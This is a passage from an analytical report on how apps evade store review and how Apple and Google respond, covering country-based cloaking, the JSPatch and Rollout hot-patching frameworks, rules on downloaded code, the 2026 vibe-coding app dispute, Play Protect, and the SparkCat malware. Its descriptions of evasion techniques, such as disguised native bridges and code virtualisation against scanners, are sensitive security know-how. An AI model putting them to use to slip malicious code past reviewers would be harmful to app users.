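A store could meet most of these conditions by testing from home and mobile connections in several countries. Rented IP addresses in data centres would be cheaper, but a developer could recognise many of them, as Trustwave recognised Google's. The phone's language and account would also have to match the country. Human reviewers could not do this for every app, because testing each of Apple's 378,000 weekly submissions for ten minutes in each of ten countries would take 630,000 hours, or 15,750 reviewers working full time. About 3,750 phones running automated tests day and night could do the same work, and a company of Apple's size could afford them.

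Automated phones would then have to recognise the behaviour that a cloaked app hides from reviewers. Software could open the same app in two countries and compare the screens, which wouldn't require a description of the hidden behaviour in advance. But legitimate apps also show different languages, prices, news and adverts in different countries. Suppose that 100 apps in 100,000 are cloaked, and that the comparison catches 95 of them but also flags 10% of the legitimate ones. It would produce 9,990 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flagged apps would be cloaked.

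The store can avoid most of those alarms by checking only apps that many people use. Daring Fireball's *9to5Mac Uncovers Dozens of Disguised Gambling Apps on the App Store* (2026) argues that Apple cannot keep out every well-disguised app and should concentrate on the most popular and lucrative ones, and that it had no excuse for letting a potato game become Brazil's leading weather app. Checking the top 20 apps in each of 25 categories would cover 500 apps per country, and a 10% false alarm rate would leave an analyst about 50 to look at. Tsai agreed that Apple can't catch everything, but thought Apple must have had the idea of checking the charts long ago and did not want to do it. These checks would limit how many people a cloaked app reaches, but they would not have helped against MySupport, which had few users.

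Such checks also have to continue after publication. Apple does recheck some published apps and has removed some for bait-and-switch. Apple (2024) reports that in 2023 it removed or rejected 40,000 apps from developers who engaged in the practice, though that count includes apps that never reached the store. But a single recheck of Collect Cards from California would still have shown a photo organiser, no matter when Apple did it.

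With user reports, reviewers don't have to guess which country to test from, because users are already there. Such reports helped to expose FomoPeek, whose victims had lost money. But people who use an app to watch free films or bet have little reason to complain, and the person in a deepfake may never have seen the app that made it. Developers can also publish in a part of the store where complaints are less visible. Tupikova (2026), in *Bitdefender*, reports that the security firm's researchers found thousands of fake casino apps in Google Play's early-access programme, where developers publish unfinished apps and users cannot leave public ratings or reviews.

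## Apple's 2017 action against hot-patching frameworks

CodePush, which the makers of Collect Cards used to change their app after approval, is one of several tools meant to let honest developers update their apps quickly. Even a crash fix has to go through store review, and *Hot or Not?* (Xie, 2016), written for the security firm FireEye, put the average wait at seven days. Hot patching avoids this review by sending the published app a script that changes its behaviour. In March 2017 Apple acted against two hot-patching frameworks, JSPatch and Rollout, and the developers it warned included some who had never used the framework in their app.

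### How a script repairs an app

A Chinese programmer known as Bang published JSPatch as free software in 2015. Rollout was a commercial service from a company of the same name. A developer built either one into her app before submitting it, and the app then fetched any available patches from a server when it started.

iOS refuses to run unsigned machine code, but this doesn't stop scripts, because JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine Apple supplies with iOS, reads them as data and carries out their instructions. On its own, such a script can do little to the app around it. JSPatch added a bridge from JavaScript to the app's native functions, which its developer had written in Objective-C and compiled into machine code. An Objective-C app looks up these functions by name in a table while it runs, and a program can change that table. Through the bridge, a script could call a native function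 by name or replace it.

Bang's own example was a crash in an app that displays a list. When the user taps a row, a function fetches the item with that number and opens it. Suppose the screen shows three rows but one item has expired, leaving only two in the app. Numbering starts at zero, so a tap on the third row requests item 2 when only items 0 and 1 exist, and the app crashes. Bang's patch replaced the function with a few lines of JavaScript that did the same job but first checked that the number of items was greater than the row number. In this case the check fails because both numbers are 2, so the tap does nothing and the app keeps running.

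If 500 people a day hit this crash, a seven-day wait for review would mean 3,500 crashes, plus more until everyone installed the update. A developer who wrote and sent the patch in three hours would cut that to about 60, plus a few among people who had not yet restarted the app.

### What else the bridge could reach

The bridge worked for any function it could name, including Apple's private ones. FireEye's researchers picked a legitimate App Store app that used JSPatch and found the downloaded patch on their test phone. The developer had encrypted the patch, but the key was in the app, so the researchers could decrypt it and write their own.

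Some published JSPatch scripts loaded a part of iOS that the app had never used and listed the 36 types of account the phone supported. Others read and changed the phone's Bluetooth state, switched its recorded network type from 3G to LTE, collected details of the user's photos, and copied text from the clipboard. The examples came from a jailbroken phone, but Xie reported that they also worked on ordinary ones. An app with JSPatch needed only a different script to reach Apple's private functions after review, whereas Jekyll had needed a planted flaw.

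The experiment showed what a hostile script could do once it was on a phone, and Xie described three ways it might get there. The app's developer might be dishonest, the supplier of an advertising component inside the app might be dishonest, or an outsider might replace the script on its way to the phone if the developer had not protected the connection (a man-in-the-middle attack). JSPatch could not directly call functions written in the language C, so recording sound or intercepting text messages would have required the developer to add more native code, which Apple's reviewers could have inspected.

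FireEye found JSPatch in 1,220 apps in the App Store and identified none of them as malicious. That is about 0.08% of the store, based on an estimate of 1.5 million apps cited by SC Magazine UK, which incorrectly gave the share as "just under a percent". The share of users who had an app with JSPatch was probably much larger, because popular Chinese apps had adopted it. The WeChat Client Technology Team's *How JSPatch Enables Dynamic iOS Updates* lists the iPhone version of WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, among them.

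The finding that none of the apps was malicious is limited because FireEye could inspect them but not scripts that a developer had not yet sent or had sent only to selected users.

In April 2016 FireEye published a similar analysis of Rollout. Rollout responded in a statement now published under the name of CloudBees, which later bought the company. It promised to block patches that called Apple's private functions, but said a hacker could build the same capability in 20 lines of code without its help. It also said its software was on 35 million devices. Apple had not yet acted by November 2016, when the consultancy Thoughtworks (2016) put JSPatch in the "Hold" category of its guide to new technology, noting that apps might load their scripts over an unencrypted connection.

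### The letters

Apple's warnings arrived on 7 March 2017, or 8 March in China. Developers copied the text into *Message from Apple Review*, a thread on Apple's forum. Apple wrote that the app, or a component linked into it, seemed to contain "code designed explicitly with the capability to change your app's behavior" after approval. It acknowledged that developers "may not be using this functionality currently" but objected to what the code could do later, such as load private parts of iOS or change the app's features. Apple also warned that an attacker could hijack even a well-meant script in transit. It told developers to remove the code before they submitted their next update.

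One developer in the thread had Rollout in his project but was not using it. A rule against misuse would not have applied to him, since he had sent no patches.

The letters cited two rules. Guideline 2.5.2 then required apps to be self-contained and did not let them "download, install, or execute code", with no exception for scripts. Clause 3.3.2 of the developer licence also banned downloaded code, but excepted scripts run by Apple's WebKit (the engine that displays web pages) or JavaScriptCore, as long as the scripts did not "change the primary purpose of the Application". The exception covered only WebKit in 2011, according to the copy in pmj (2011), *iOS developer program license agreement section 3.3.2*. By August 2015 Apple had added JavaScriptCore, the engine JSPatch ran on.

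A patch that only stopped a crash therefore had a good claim to the licence's exception, since JavaScriptCore ran it and the app's purpose stayed the same. Apple had a stronger case under the guideline, which it in effect read as prohibiting the bridge itself, regardless of which scripts had used it.

The letter also alarmed developers who had never heard of hot patching, because it named several ordinary functions that find or replace other functions by name. Apple objected to passing them "arbitrary parameters". A static check can find a private function's name in the submitted file, but not if the name arrives later in a script. Several developers in the thread worked this out, but others feared Apple was about to ban tools they used every day. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer quoted in Tsai's *Apple Rejecting Apps That Use Rollout* (2017), thought Apple should simply have announced that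 it did not allow Rollout.

### Apps that inherited JSPatch

Many app developers had never chosen JSPatch. It came inside components from other companies, including Getui, which delivers notifications, and AMap, Alibaba's mapping service, according to Tencent TDS Service's *Apple Cracks Down on iOS Hot‑Update Frameworks*. Tencent's crash-reporting service, Bugly, had a hot-patching edition built on JSPatch. Tencent told customers using that edition to switch to the one that only reported crashes.

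Apple did not tell developers which component was at fault. Lightrun's *App Rejected from App Store* preserves a discussion by one team whose app was rejected on 17 March. The team listed 14 packages in its app and suspected CodePush, but after it removed CodePush and resubmitted, Apple rejected the app again with the same message. On 4 April the team found the cause, JSPatch, inside AMap, which was itself inside a hardware manufacturer's kit. The kit was not among the 14 packages, so removing them one by one would not have solved the problem, and the team could not simply read the kit's code because it came compiled.

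Xie had warned of the same danger in advertising components. Apple forced suppliers to remove a capability that many of their customers did not know was in their apps.

There seems to be no official count of the letters. The closest figure is FireEye's count of 1,220 apps, but it was more than a year old when Apple sent the letters, and it left out apps that used only Rollout.

### Why React Native was spared

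The same team's discussion worried thousands of other developers because the app used React Native, Facebook's framework for writing most of an app in JavaScript. With CodePush, a developer can replace that JavaScript after approval. Read strictly, the opening sentence of Apple's letter could have applied to every such app.

Monterail (2017), a software company, concluded that Apple had acted only against libraries that changed an app's native code while it ran. This is a better explanation than the one in Dice's *Apple Warns Developers Using Insecure Third-Party Tools* (2017), which said that React Native did not directly use the functions Apple had named. Dice's explanation cannot be quite right, since the rejected team found one of those functions in React Native's own code.

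In a React Native app, JavaScript can normally call only the native functions that the developer, or the author of a library the developer uses, exposed in the submitted file. Replacing the script can give the app new screens and logic, but the new script still can't call arbitrary iOS functions. A reviewer could list the native functions the script can call. With JSPatch, that list would have included nearly all of Apple's Objective-C APIs, public and private.

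Apple based its restriction on what a script could reach, so it still allowed CodePush, which lets a developer replace most of what users see. That left room for deception, and seven years later CodePush was in Collect Cards. One participant in the Apple thread had warned in 2017 that React Native deserved the same scrutiny.

### The arguments for and against

Before the letters, Rollout had told customers that it complied with Apple's rules. It said code could be sent past the store if WebKit or JavaScriptCore ran the code and the code added no features. It described its patches as small repairs, changes to messages, and extra logging to diagnose faults. After the letters, Rollout replied that Apple had not changed its guidelines but that they were now "being interpreted in a more narrow way". The claim is partly fair, because Apple had left JSPatch and Rollout in the store for well over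 a year after FireEye's first report. But Rollout sold a way around review, so it had reason to expect that Apple might object. One developer in the Apple thread had examined Rollout when it came out and stayed away partly because of that risk.

Verwer (2017), in *Issue 291* of his newsletter *iOS Dev Weekly*, supported the rule but not the way Apple enforced it. He wanted developers who used only Apple's tools and those who used patching services to face the same conditions, but he called it "completely unacceptable" to enforce the rule without notice or explanation after years of tolerance. He disclosed that Rollout had sponsored the newsletter several times, which makes his support for the rule more persuasive. Developers with apps already on sale got some time to comply, while those with an update waiting in March got none. On 1 June Apple wrote again to developers who had not complied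 and gave them until 12 June, after which it might remove their apps, according to *苹果再次重申全面禁止热更新,不移除相关代码就下架* (2017), a report from the Chinese open-source community 开源中国社区.

Mike Ash, another developer whom Tsai quotes, doubted that Apple could enforce its ban on private functions by scanning. He argued that the phone does not distinguish private functions from public ones, and that developers can disguise calls to private ones in unlimited ways. He compared the ban to an "employees only" sign on an unlocked door. In his view, anything that needs protecting belongs in a separate process, where Apple had put text messages in iOS 6. His argument weakens one of Apple's reasons for the letters but leaves the other intact, which is that the app on the user's phone may no longer be the one Apple approved.

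Rollout proposed a compromise in an open letter that Apple World Today reported. Developers would send each patch to Apple for signing, and phones would run only signed patches. Signing would stop an outsider from swapping the script in transit, but it would not stop a dishonest developer unless Apple also inspected each patch. Thorough inspection would bring back some of the delay that hot patching was meant to avoid. Even without inspection, Apple would have a copy of every script and the name of its sender. A developer who already planned to sign his patches and send them over an encrypted connection asked about this on Apple's forum, in *Warnings on the use of jsPatch*, but nobody from Apple answered there.

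### Banning the capability

To punish only the misuse of hot patching, Apple would have had to see every script sent to every phone. The bridge between those scripts and the app's native code was in the submitted file, where static analysis could look for it. As with its rule on hidden features, Apple didn't have to prove intent.

Apple's action hurt honest developers, whose customers had to live with bugs for longer, though this harm has probably shrunk as Apple's reviews have become faster.

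The ban works less well against people who mean to break it. *你的项目中还用热修复吗?*, an undated, unsigned post by the Chinese developers' group 知识小集, reports that some companies went on using disguised copies of JSPatch. It gives no numbers, but it fits Ash's point about disguise and Rollout's about the 20 lines. The ban still made finding such a bridge more informative. In 2016, a bridge was one of more than a thousand, nearly all of them presumably harmless. After 2017, the bridge itself broke Apple's rules, and disguising it suggested that the developer knew this.

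False alarms also continued. In March 2020, a developer asked Alibaba Cloud (2020) whether its feedback component had triggered a later version of the message, which threatened to close the developer's account and any linked to it. Alibaba replied that the component contained no hot patching and advised the developer to appeal if nothing else in the app contained any.

Bang advised developers to stop using JSPatch for the time being and to negotiate with Apple's reviewers. The project's public code last changed in December 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. Rollout's successor, CloudBees Feature Management, is still on sale and now mainly provides remote switches. CloudBees' *Feature management iOS SDK changelog* lists new versions of the iPhone SDK as late as September 2024.

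## Downloaded code that the stores allow

Apple's letters of 2017 stopped JSPatch and Rollout, but developers could still use CodePush to send new scripts to published apps. No store could ban all downloaded code, because every web page is code that a phone downloads and runs, so Apple and Google permit some of it under written conditions. For example, the developer of a recipe app that uses the camera so people can photograph their cooking might want to send out three scripts after approval. The first repairs a crash, the second adds a meal planner, and the third opens a casino.

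### What the rules require

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 requires apps to be self-contained and forbids them to download, install or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". The 2017 version lacked that qualification and covered any downloaded code. Under the present wording, the crash fix should pass because the repaired screen does what Apple approved, but the meal planner and the casino fail. Apple makes an exception for apps that teach programming, which may download code if the user can see and edit all of it and the app uses it for no other purpose.

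Apple's developer licence is more lenient. Apple has reworded the clause on scripts that it cited in 2017, now numbered 3.3.1(B). *Apple rejected*, an undated thread on the forum of Expo, which makes tools for React Native apps, quotes the clause's three conditions for interpreted code. This is code that another program reads and carries out, as a browser does with JavaScript. The code must not give the app features inconsistent with its advertised purpose, create a store for other code, or bypass signing, the sandbox or other protections. Apple repeated the first condition in 2026, in a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps*. The meal planner passes under the licence because planning meals suits a recipe app.

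In October 2026 Apple moved its ban on hidden and dormant features into a new guideline, 2.5.19, according to its developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Apple gives the example of adding features that were missing from the submitted version, and threatens offenders with removal and expulsion. This may be the strengthening that Apple mentioned when *Wired* exposed the deepfake apps. A cautious developer would submit the planner as an ordinary update, which Apple usually reviews within a day, and use her scripts only for repairs.

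Apple's Guideline 4.7 covers software that is separate from the submitted file, such as small apps and games written for the web, chatbots and plug-ins. Apple holds the developer of the app that offers this software responsible for all of it. The developer must filter objectionable material, handle complaints and keep an index that links to every item. The developer may not give the software access to iOS functions without Apple's permission, or share a user's data or permissions with it without asking the user each time.

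Google forbids apps on Google Play to download compiled Android code from anywhere else. It exempts code that runs in an interpreter or virtual machine with only indirect access to Android's functions, such as JavaScript in a web view, which can act only through the app. Scripts loaded later must not make violations of Google's other policies possible. SMS Bloxer, whose JavaScript bridge let a web page steal contacts, would fail that condition.

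| Rule | Test | Crash fix | Meal planner | Casino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple 2.5.2 | Does the code add or change a feature? | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Apple licence | Does it fit the advertised purpose, without opening a store or bypassing iOS's protections? | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Apple 4.7 | Is it a separate item that the host lists and answers for, with no unapproved access to iOS functions? | not covered | allowed as a mini-app | forbidden |
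| Google Play | Does compiled code come from Google Play, and do scripts keep to Google's policies? | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

### Updates over the air

A React Native app has a native part, which the phone runs directly, and a bundle of JavaScript. When the app starts, it can check a server for a newer bundle, download it and run it the next time the user opens the app. Developers call this an over-the-air update. Microsoft closed CodePush, its service for these updates, in March 2025 and published the server's code so that others could run it. Expo and several smaller companies offer similar services.

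Expo matches each update to a version label for the native part of the app, which prevents crashes from scripts calling functions the installed app lacks. Nobody at Apple or Google inspects the script before it reaches users. A new script can call only the native functions in the submitted file, so the recipe app's script could use the camera but could not read the address book if the developer had left out the native code for it. If the developer abuses the method, the store can remove the app and expel her, but the last script she sent stays on phones until she replaces it or the user deletes the app.

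The developer who started the Expo thread had received a rejection worded like Apple's 2017 letters. His app had over-the-air updates switched on, but nobody in the thread established that they were the cause. An Expo representative replied that its service was building about 1,000 iPhone apps a day and that this was the only such report. That suggests Apple tolerated such updates, though developers may not have reported every rejection to Expo.

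### Web views

The stores do not check the pages that an app shows in a web view, and the pages' owner can change them at any time. Apple requires apps that browse the web to use WebKit unless it has approved another engine, and it rejects apps that are little more than a repackaged website. WebKit now runs each page in a separate process from the app, so an attacker who breaks into the page does not immediately control the app. However, the page can still use any function that the developer has connected to it through a bridge.

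In 2019 Apple barred apps from using web code outside the submitted file for real-money gambling, lotteries or charitable donations, and gave existing apps until 3 March 2020 to comply (MacRumors, 2020). Apple explained that an app's core features belong in the file it reviews. The disguised betting apps in Brazil instead kept their betting on a web page outside that file. Apple can remove such an app, but it cannot take down the web page, which the operator can show again in another app.

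### Mini-programs

WeChat lets other companies publish mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat. A restaurant can take orders through one without asking customers to install a separate app. Tencent, WeChat's owner, reviews each version before publishing it. The mini-program's code runs in an environment that WeChat supplies and can call only the functions WeChat offers. If it requests the user's location, WeChat asks the user for permission. Tencent can suspend a mini-program that breaks its rules.

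WeChat therefore works much like a store inside an app, which Apple's licence would forbid if guideline 4.7 did not allow it. Since November 2025, Apple's *Mini Apps Partner Program* has also let hosts keep 85% of qualifying sales in mini-apps made by other companies, instead of the 70% they would keep under Apple's standard terms. In return, hosts must use Apple's payment system and age-range service, tell Apple about purchases when users request refunds, and submit a list of their mini-apps for Apple's approval.

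Apple approves the list but leaves the host to ensure that each mini-app obeys the rules. Apple could not tell from a list of names and descriptions that a mini-app had changed its code. If a mini-app breaks a guideline, Apple can reject the host's whole app, so the host has reason to check.

### Modules delivered by Google Play

Google also lets developers divide an Android app into modules that the phone downloads from Google Play as needed. A game might download its later levels only when the player reaches them. The developer uploads all the modules with the app, so Google can examine them before publication. Android installs a module only if it carries the same signature as the app, and the module shares the app's sandbox and permissions. Google can punish abuse as it would in any other app.

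This method loads code dynamically, but the store already has the code. The Santa Barbara team tested Google's review in 2013 with an app that downloaded a second file, and with this method the app could not have kept that file from Google. A developer's server can still decide which phones fetch a module, so a reviewer who only runs the app may never see it. The reviewer would have to read the module's code.

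### Reach and responsibility

All these permissions except the one for Google's own modules let developers run code that the store has not inspected. The stores manage the risk by limiting what the code can reach or by holding the host responsible for it. For over-the-air updates, they rely mainly on limiting the code to the native functions already in the submitted file. For mini-programs they do both, since the host decides which functions to offer and can be punished if something goes wrong.

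Limiting what downloaded code can access protects what is on the phone. It does little against the casinos, pirated films and deepfake services that earlier operators hid in their apps, because those needed only a screen and a network connection. Against these, a store has to rely on punishing the host app's developer, which works only if the developer has much to lose. Tencent would lose its iPhone users in China, but the people behind the Brazilian betting apps used a separate developer account for each app, so banning one account would remove only one app.

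### The dispute over AI coding apps

In 2026 Apple applied these rules to "vibe coding" apps, in which a user describes a program in plain language and an AI model writes it. Someone might ask for a tool that splits restaurant bills and try it on the phone a minute later. Apple's reviewers cannot have inspected that tool, and the developer cannot have described it in the submission notes, because it did not exist when the app was reviewed.

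Replit and Vibecode, two such apps, could not get updates approved in early 2026. In March the news site The Information reported that Apple was refusing them for running code that altered their own functions or those of other apps. Apple said it had no rule against vibe coding as such. heise's *Apple blocks updates for vibe-coding apps* reports that Apple had discussed possible solutions with the developers in three phone calls over two months.

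Apple was expected to approve Replit's update if the app opened generated programs in an outside browser instead of in a web view. Apple's reviewers indicated that they would probably approve Vibecode's update if the app stopped making software for Apple devices.

Replit had objected that the generated code ran in a separate virtual machine and that its app only displayed the result, much as a social media app opens a link. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* says Apple's reviewers initially rejected this argument. The argument is partly right, because a web view gives a page little access to the phone unless the app includes a bridge between the page and its native functions. But reviewers would have to check that there was no bridge, and that later scripts could not use native functions already in the app. They would not need to check this if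 the page opened in an outside browser, because Replit's app cannot connect its functions to a page there.

Replit could hardly have used the rule on mini-apps instead because, read literally, it would require the host to index every generated program. If 10,000 people each made five versions a day, the host would have to list and be responsible for 50,000 new items daily.

A third app, Anything, entered the App Store in November 2025, but Apple blocked its updates from December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). The company then submitted a version that previewed programs in a web browser, but Apple rejected it and removed the app on 26 March. The app returned on 3 April, but AppleInsider found it gone again the following Monday. This time Apple objected that the app marketed itself as an app maker, according to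 TechCrunch reporting cited in Gadget Hacks' *Replit iPhone App Update Arrives After 4-Month App Store Review Issue*.

### Protecting review or protecting Apple's business

heise traces Apple's rule to apps that look harmless in the store and download forbidden content later, which is how Happy Daily English worked. The rule is much older than AI coding apps. Apple also applies it where it earns less. For iPhone apps distributed outside the App Store in the European Union and Japan, Apple enforces only some of its guidelines. These include 2.5.2 and the ban on giving mini-apps unapproved access to iOS functions, but not the requirement for an index or the rules on payment. In the EU, Apple's new terms give it 5% of digital sales in such apps. If Apple cared only about commission, it would have less reason to enforce 2.5.2 there.

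Apple does have money at stake, because it loses its commission when someone makes her own bill splitter instead of buying one. Coding apps also compete with Xcode, Apple's own programming tool, to which it has added AI from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gene Burrus, a competition lawyer, told The Information that Apple had a history of blocking apps that create competition on its platform. Lost commissions explain Apple's treatment of Replit's web apps better than its treatment of Anything, whose users had published thousands of apps in the App Store, where Apple could earn from them.

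Some of Apple's actions are hard to explain as protection of users. Tsai's *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (2026) asks why Apple blocked updates if the apps already broke long-standing rules. Blocking updates may have been a milder way to put pressure on the developers, but it did not make existing users safer, and for months people could still download the versions Apple objected to. Apple also refused Anything's browser preview after suggesting much the same fix to Replit. A change in Anything's marketing would not have altered what its code could do.

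Apple did not treat all of Replit's competitors this way. Vercel's v0, which has similar functions, kept publishing updates, and Lovable, which makes websites and web apps, launched without the delays Replit faced. This counts against both a general campaign to suppress competition and the idea that Apple applied one clear safety test. Gadget Hacks suggests that Lovable avoided trouble by running generated programs in the browser from the start.

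The growing number of submissions is a less convincing motive. Burkhardt (2026), in *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*, cites a statement at Apple's June conference that developers were submitting over 1,000 apps an hour. But people can use the same coding services in a browser, so removing the iPhone apps would do little to reduce submissions. Apple dealt with low-quality apps separately, through stricter rules published the same month.

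Guideline 2.5.2 gave Apple reasonable grounds to object to programs running inside Replit's app. Apple demanded more of Vibecode and Anything than it needed to protect app review, because any app their users made for the App Store would still have to pass that review.

Replit published its first update in four months in mid-May 2026. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, had earlier called Apple's reason for the delay a "total lie" and said he was willing to go to court, according to iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026). AppleInsider (2026) noted that neither company explained whether Replit had changed its previews. Gadget Hacks inferred from other recent approvals that an app may write and edit programs as long as a browser runs them, but Apple has not confirmed this. Vibecode was still waiting for its updates in mid-May. Apple's list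 of guideline changes in October did not include guidelines 2.5.2 or 4.7.

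## Scanning apps on the phone after installation

A store's rules on downloaded code work only if somebody notices when a developer breaks them, and by then the app is already on people's phones. Google and Apple therefore also scan installed apps. On-device scanning can catch code that reached the phone after approval. It also runs on the phones of ordinary users, who are the intended targets of a cloaked app's hidden behaviour. But it often catches an app only after the app has taken some users' money or data.

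### How Google Play Protect works

Google Play Protect is the malware scanner on Android phones that have Google's services. It covers apps from Google Play and from anywhere else. Suppose that someone receives a text message about a parcel, follows the link and downloads a tracking app from a website. Play Protect can examine the app at several points:

1. When the user starts the installation, Play Protect compares the app with those Google has already analysed. If it matches known malware, Play Protect warns the user or blocks the app.
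2. If Google has never seen the app, Play Protect can offer to scan it on the spot, a feature Google introduced in October 2023. The phone extracts features of the code and sends them to Google's servers, which analyse them and return a verdict before the installation goes ahead.
3. Play Protect also considers where the app came from and what it asks for. If it came from a browser or messaging app and requests a sensitive permission that fraudsters often abuse, Play Protect may block it automatically. Google calls this enhanced fraud protection.
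4. After installation, Play Protect keeps scanning the app, so it can still act if Google identifies the app as malware a month later.
5. On some phones, starting with Google's own Pixels in 2024, it also watches how apps use sensitive permissions and interact with other apps. The phone does this analysis itself, but it can send a suspicious app to Google for a closer look.

Google can also remotely disable apps or delete them from phones. In June 2010 it deleted the remaining copies of two apps that Jon Oberheide had published as an experiment, two years before he and Miller investigated Bouncer. One of them posed as a preview of a *Twilight* film.

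How well these checks work against a dropper depends on how it delivers its payload. If the dropper installs a second app, Android treats this as a new installation, so Play Protect can examine the malware then. If the dropper loads the payload inside itself, nothing new is installed. The earlier scan covered only the dropper's own code, so Play Protect has to recognise the malware by what it does while running.

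Behaviour can be ambiguous too. As Tsai pointed out, MySupport mostly tricked people into granting it permissions. A monitor that checked only for unauthorised access would have missed most of its spying. It would have had to detect more unusual behaviour, such as an app repeatedly recording sound in the background and stopping whenever the owner unlocked the phone.

### What Google's figures count

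Google published its latest yearly figures for Play Protect in February 2026. The right-hand column below is calculated from those figures, using the 2.8 billion phones that enhanced fraud protection covers.

| Google's figure for 2025 | What it works out to |
|---|---|
| Over 350 billion apps scanned a day | About 125 per phone per day |
| Over 27 million new malicious apps found outside Google Play | About 74,000 a day |
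| 266 million risky installation attempts blocked | One a year for every 10 or 11 phones |
| 872,000 high-risk apps among the blocked | About 305 attempts per app |

The 350 billion is much less impressive than it sounds, because it counts an app such as WhatsApp again on every phone that has it. A phone may well have 125 apps, including those that came with it, so the figure probably means that Play Protect checks each installed app about once a day.

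The 27 million figure is closer to a measure of detection, but criminals often make many slightly different copies of one malicious app so that scanners won't recognise them, so the number of separate schemes is probably far smaller. The figure also covers only apps from outside Google Play, so it doesn't measure how often Play Protect catches apps that Google's reviewers approved.

Google describes the 266 million blocked installation attempts as "risky", not malicious. Enhanced fraud protection assesses an app by its source and permissions, which can be the same for harmless and malicious apps. In ThreatFabric's test, the scan blocked an ordinary messaging app. Some of the 266 million attempts must therefore have involved harmless apps, though Google did not estimate how many.

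In independent tests, Play Protect missed both ThreatFabric's dropper and the 765 stalkerware apps that asked for no permissions. These results are compatible with Google's figures, because Google counts what it caught, while the researchers chose apps of a kind that a scanner is likely to miss. Neither source gives the share of all malware that Play Protect detects. The tests do show that apps get through more easily when they leave the dangerous step to another app, and criminals can learn this too.

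### Apple's power to stop an installed app

Apple's older way of stopping an app is to revoke the certificate used to sign it, after which iPhones will not open any app that depends on that certificate. In January 2019 Apple did this to Facebook, which had used a certificate meant for its employees' apps to give the public a research app that monitored what people did on their phones. The revocation also stopped Facebook's internal apps, because they depended on the same certificate.

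Revoking a developer's certificate is a crude tool, and it works better on apps from outside the App Store than on apps from inside it. Apple signs the copies that the App Store distributes, so revoking the developer's certificate does not disable them. Removing an app from the store does not disable installed copies either. After Apple removed Fortnite, people who already had the game could still open it.

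iPhones and iPads now also regularly check installed apps from other developers for "malware identified by Apple", according to Apple's *If your iPhone or iPad warns you that a third-party app contains malware*. If the device finds any, it prevents the app from opening and displays an alert with a button to delete the app. The app's page in Settings gives more information and may offer a newer version. Users can still re-enable the app there after confirming the choice.

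iPhone owners were seeing this alert by the autumn of 2026. It is narrower than Play Protect as Google describes it, because it depends on Apple having identified the malware already. Play Protect also tries to judge apps that nobody at Google has seen before. This matters less on an iPhone, where most apps come from the App Store and Apple therefore has a copy of each one. It still leaves the alert dependent on someone finding the malware first, and in the cases of MySupport and FomoPeek that was someone outside Apple.

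### SparkCat

SparkCat, the malware component in the best-known case of the alert, waited for users to open a support chat and then searched their pictures for seed phrases. According to Securelist, it recognised text in images on the phone itself using Google's ML Kit, a set of tools that many legitimate apps include. Its server supplied a list of keywords, and SparkCat uploaded only the pictures whose text matched.

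SparkCat was hard to notice from outside because it uploaded only selected pictures. Uploading every picture would have produced a lot of traffic, but uploading three screenshots out of 2,000 looks like someone sending pictures to customer support. The server could also change what SparkCat looked for. According to Securelist, SparkCat had been active since March 2024, and people had downloaded the infected apps from Google Play more than 242,000 times.

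Apple removed 11 infected apps in February 2025, after Kaspersky's report. Engadget's *Kaspersky researchers find screenshot-reading malware on the App Store and Google Play* (2025) reports Apple's statement that these apps shared code with 89 others it had previously rejected or removed. If Apple had acted against the 89 because of that code, it should have been able to recognise the code in the 11. If it had acted for unrelated reasons, perhaps nobody had noticed the shared code until Kaspersky explained it. Either way, Apple could search for the code in the store and on phones, but only once somebody had understood what it did.

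Kaspersky could not tell whether the apps' developers had added SparkCat deliberately. Some of the apps, including food delivery services, seemed legitimate, and their developers may have received SparkCat inside another company's component, as many developers had received JSPatch. Other apps appeared to exist only to attract victims.

CNews' *Троянец SparkCat возвращается* (2026) reported that SparkCat had returned in April 2026. Kaspersky found it in two apps on the App Store and one on Google Play, including messaging apps for businesses and food delivery apps. The Android version searched pictures for Japanese, Korean and Chinese keywords, while the iPhone version searched for seed phrases in English, so its potential victims were more widespread. Kaspersky thought the same people had written the old and new versions.

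The new Android version also used code virtualisation, which translates parts of the program into custom instructions and includes an interpreter to run them. An analyst must work out how the interpreter functions before reading the translated code. A scanner that compares apps with known malware may find no match, even though the app still reads the user's pictures in the same way.

On Android, a user can install a second scanner from a security company, but on an iPhone that company can do much less. CNews reports that Kaspersky's iPhone product can warn users when an app tries to send data to the attackers' server but, because of how iOS is built, cannot examine the app itself. In 2013, Wang and colleagues asked Apple to support security monitoring of running apps. If Apple keeps outside companies from examining other apps on the phone, iPhone users have to rely almost entirely on Apple's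 own check.

### Wukong

In October 2026, Bodu News reported that Wukong, a food delivery app used in China and Southeast Asia, contained malware, and users were told to delete the app. iPhone users had seen Apple's security warning on an earlier version. Cybernews' *Apple flags Chinese food app over malware that steals data*, which draws on reports by Crypto News and Bodu News, identifies the malware as SparkCat.

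Wukong then returned to the App Store, published by the Malaysian company PGI Cipta Sdn Bhd instead of Gokoo Online Co., Ltd. Version 1.0.7, released on 24 November, fixed several faults, including crashes when people searched for restaurants. The list of changes did not mention malware, and Cybernews advised people not to install the app.

That silence is weak evidence either way, since a company that had removed SparkCat might not want to remind its customers of it, and one that had kept it would be unlikely to say so. The app may have changed publisher because it was sold, or because its operators wanted to escape the earlier warning. An analyst could learn more by searching version 1.0.7 for SparkCat's code. Apple knew what the earlier version contained and presumably did this before approving the new one, which is some reason to think the known code is gone, though a better-disguised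 version might not have matched.

If Apple's check recognises the malicious code itself, the alert will appear for any app that contains it, even one from another publisher. But if the check recognises only a particular app, operators can escape it by publishing again from another account, as the operators of Brazil's hidden betting apps could.

### How malware responds

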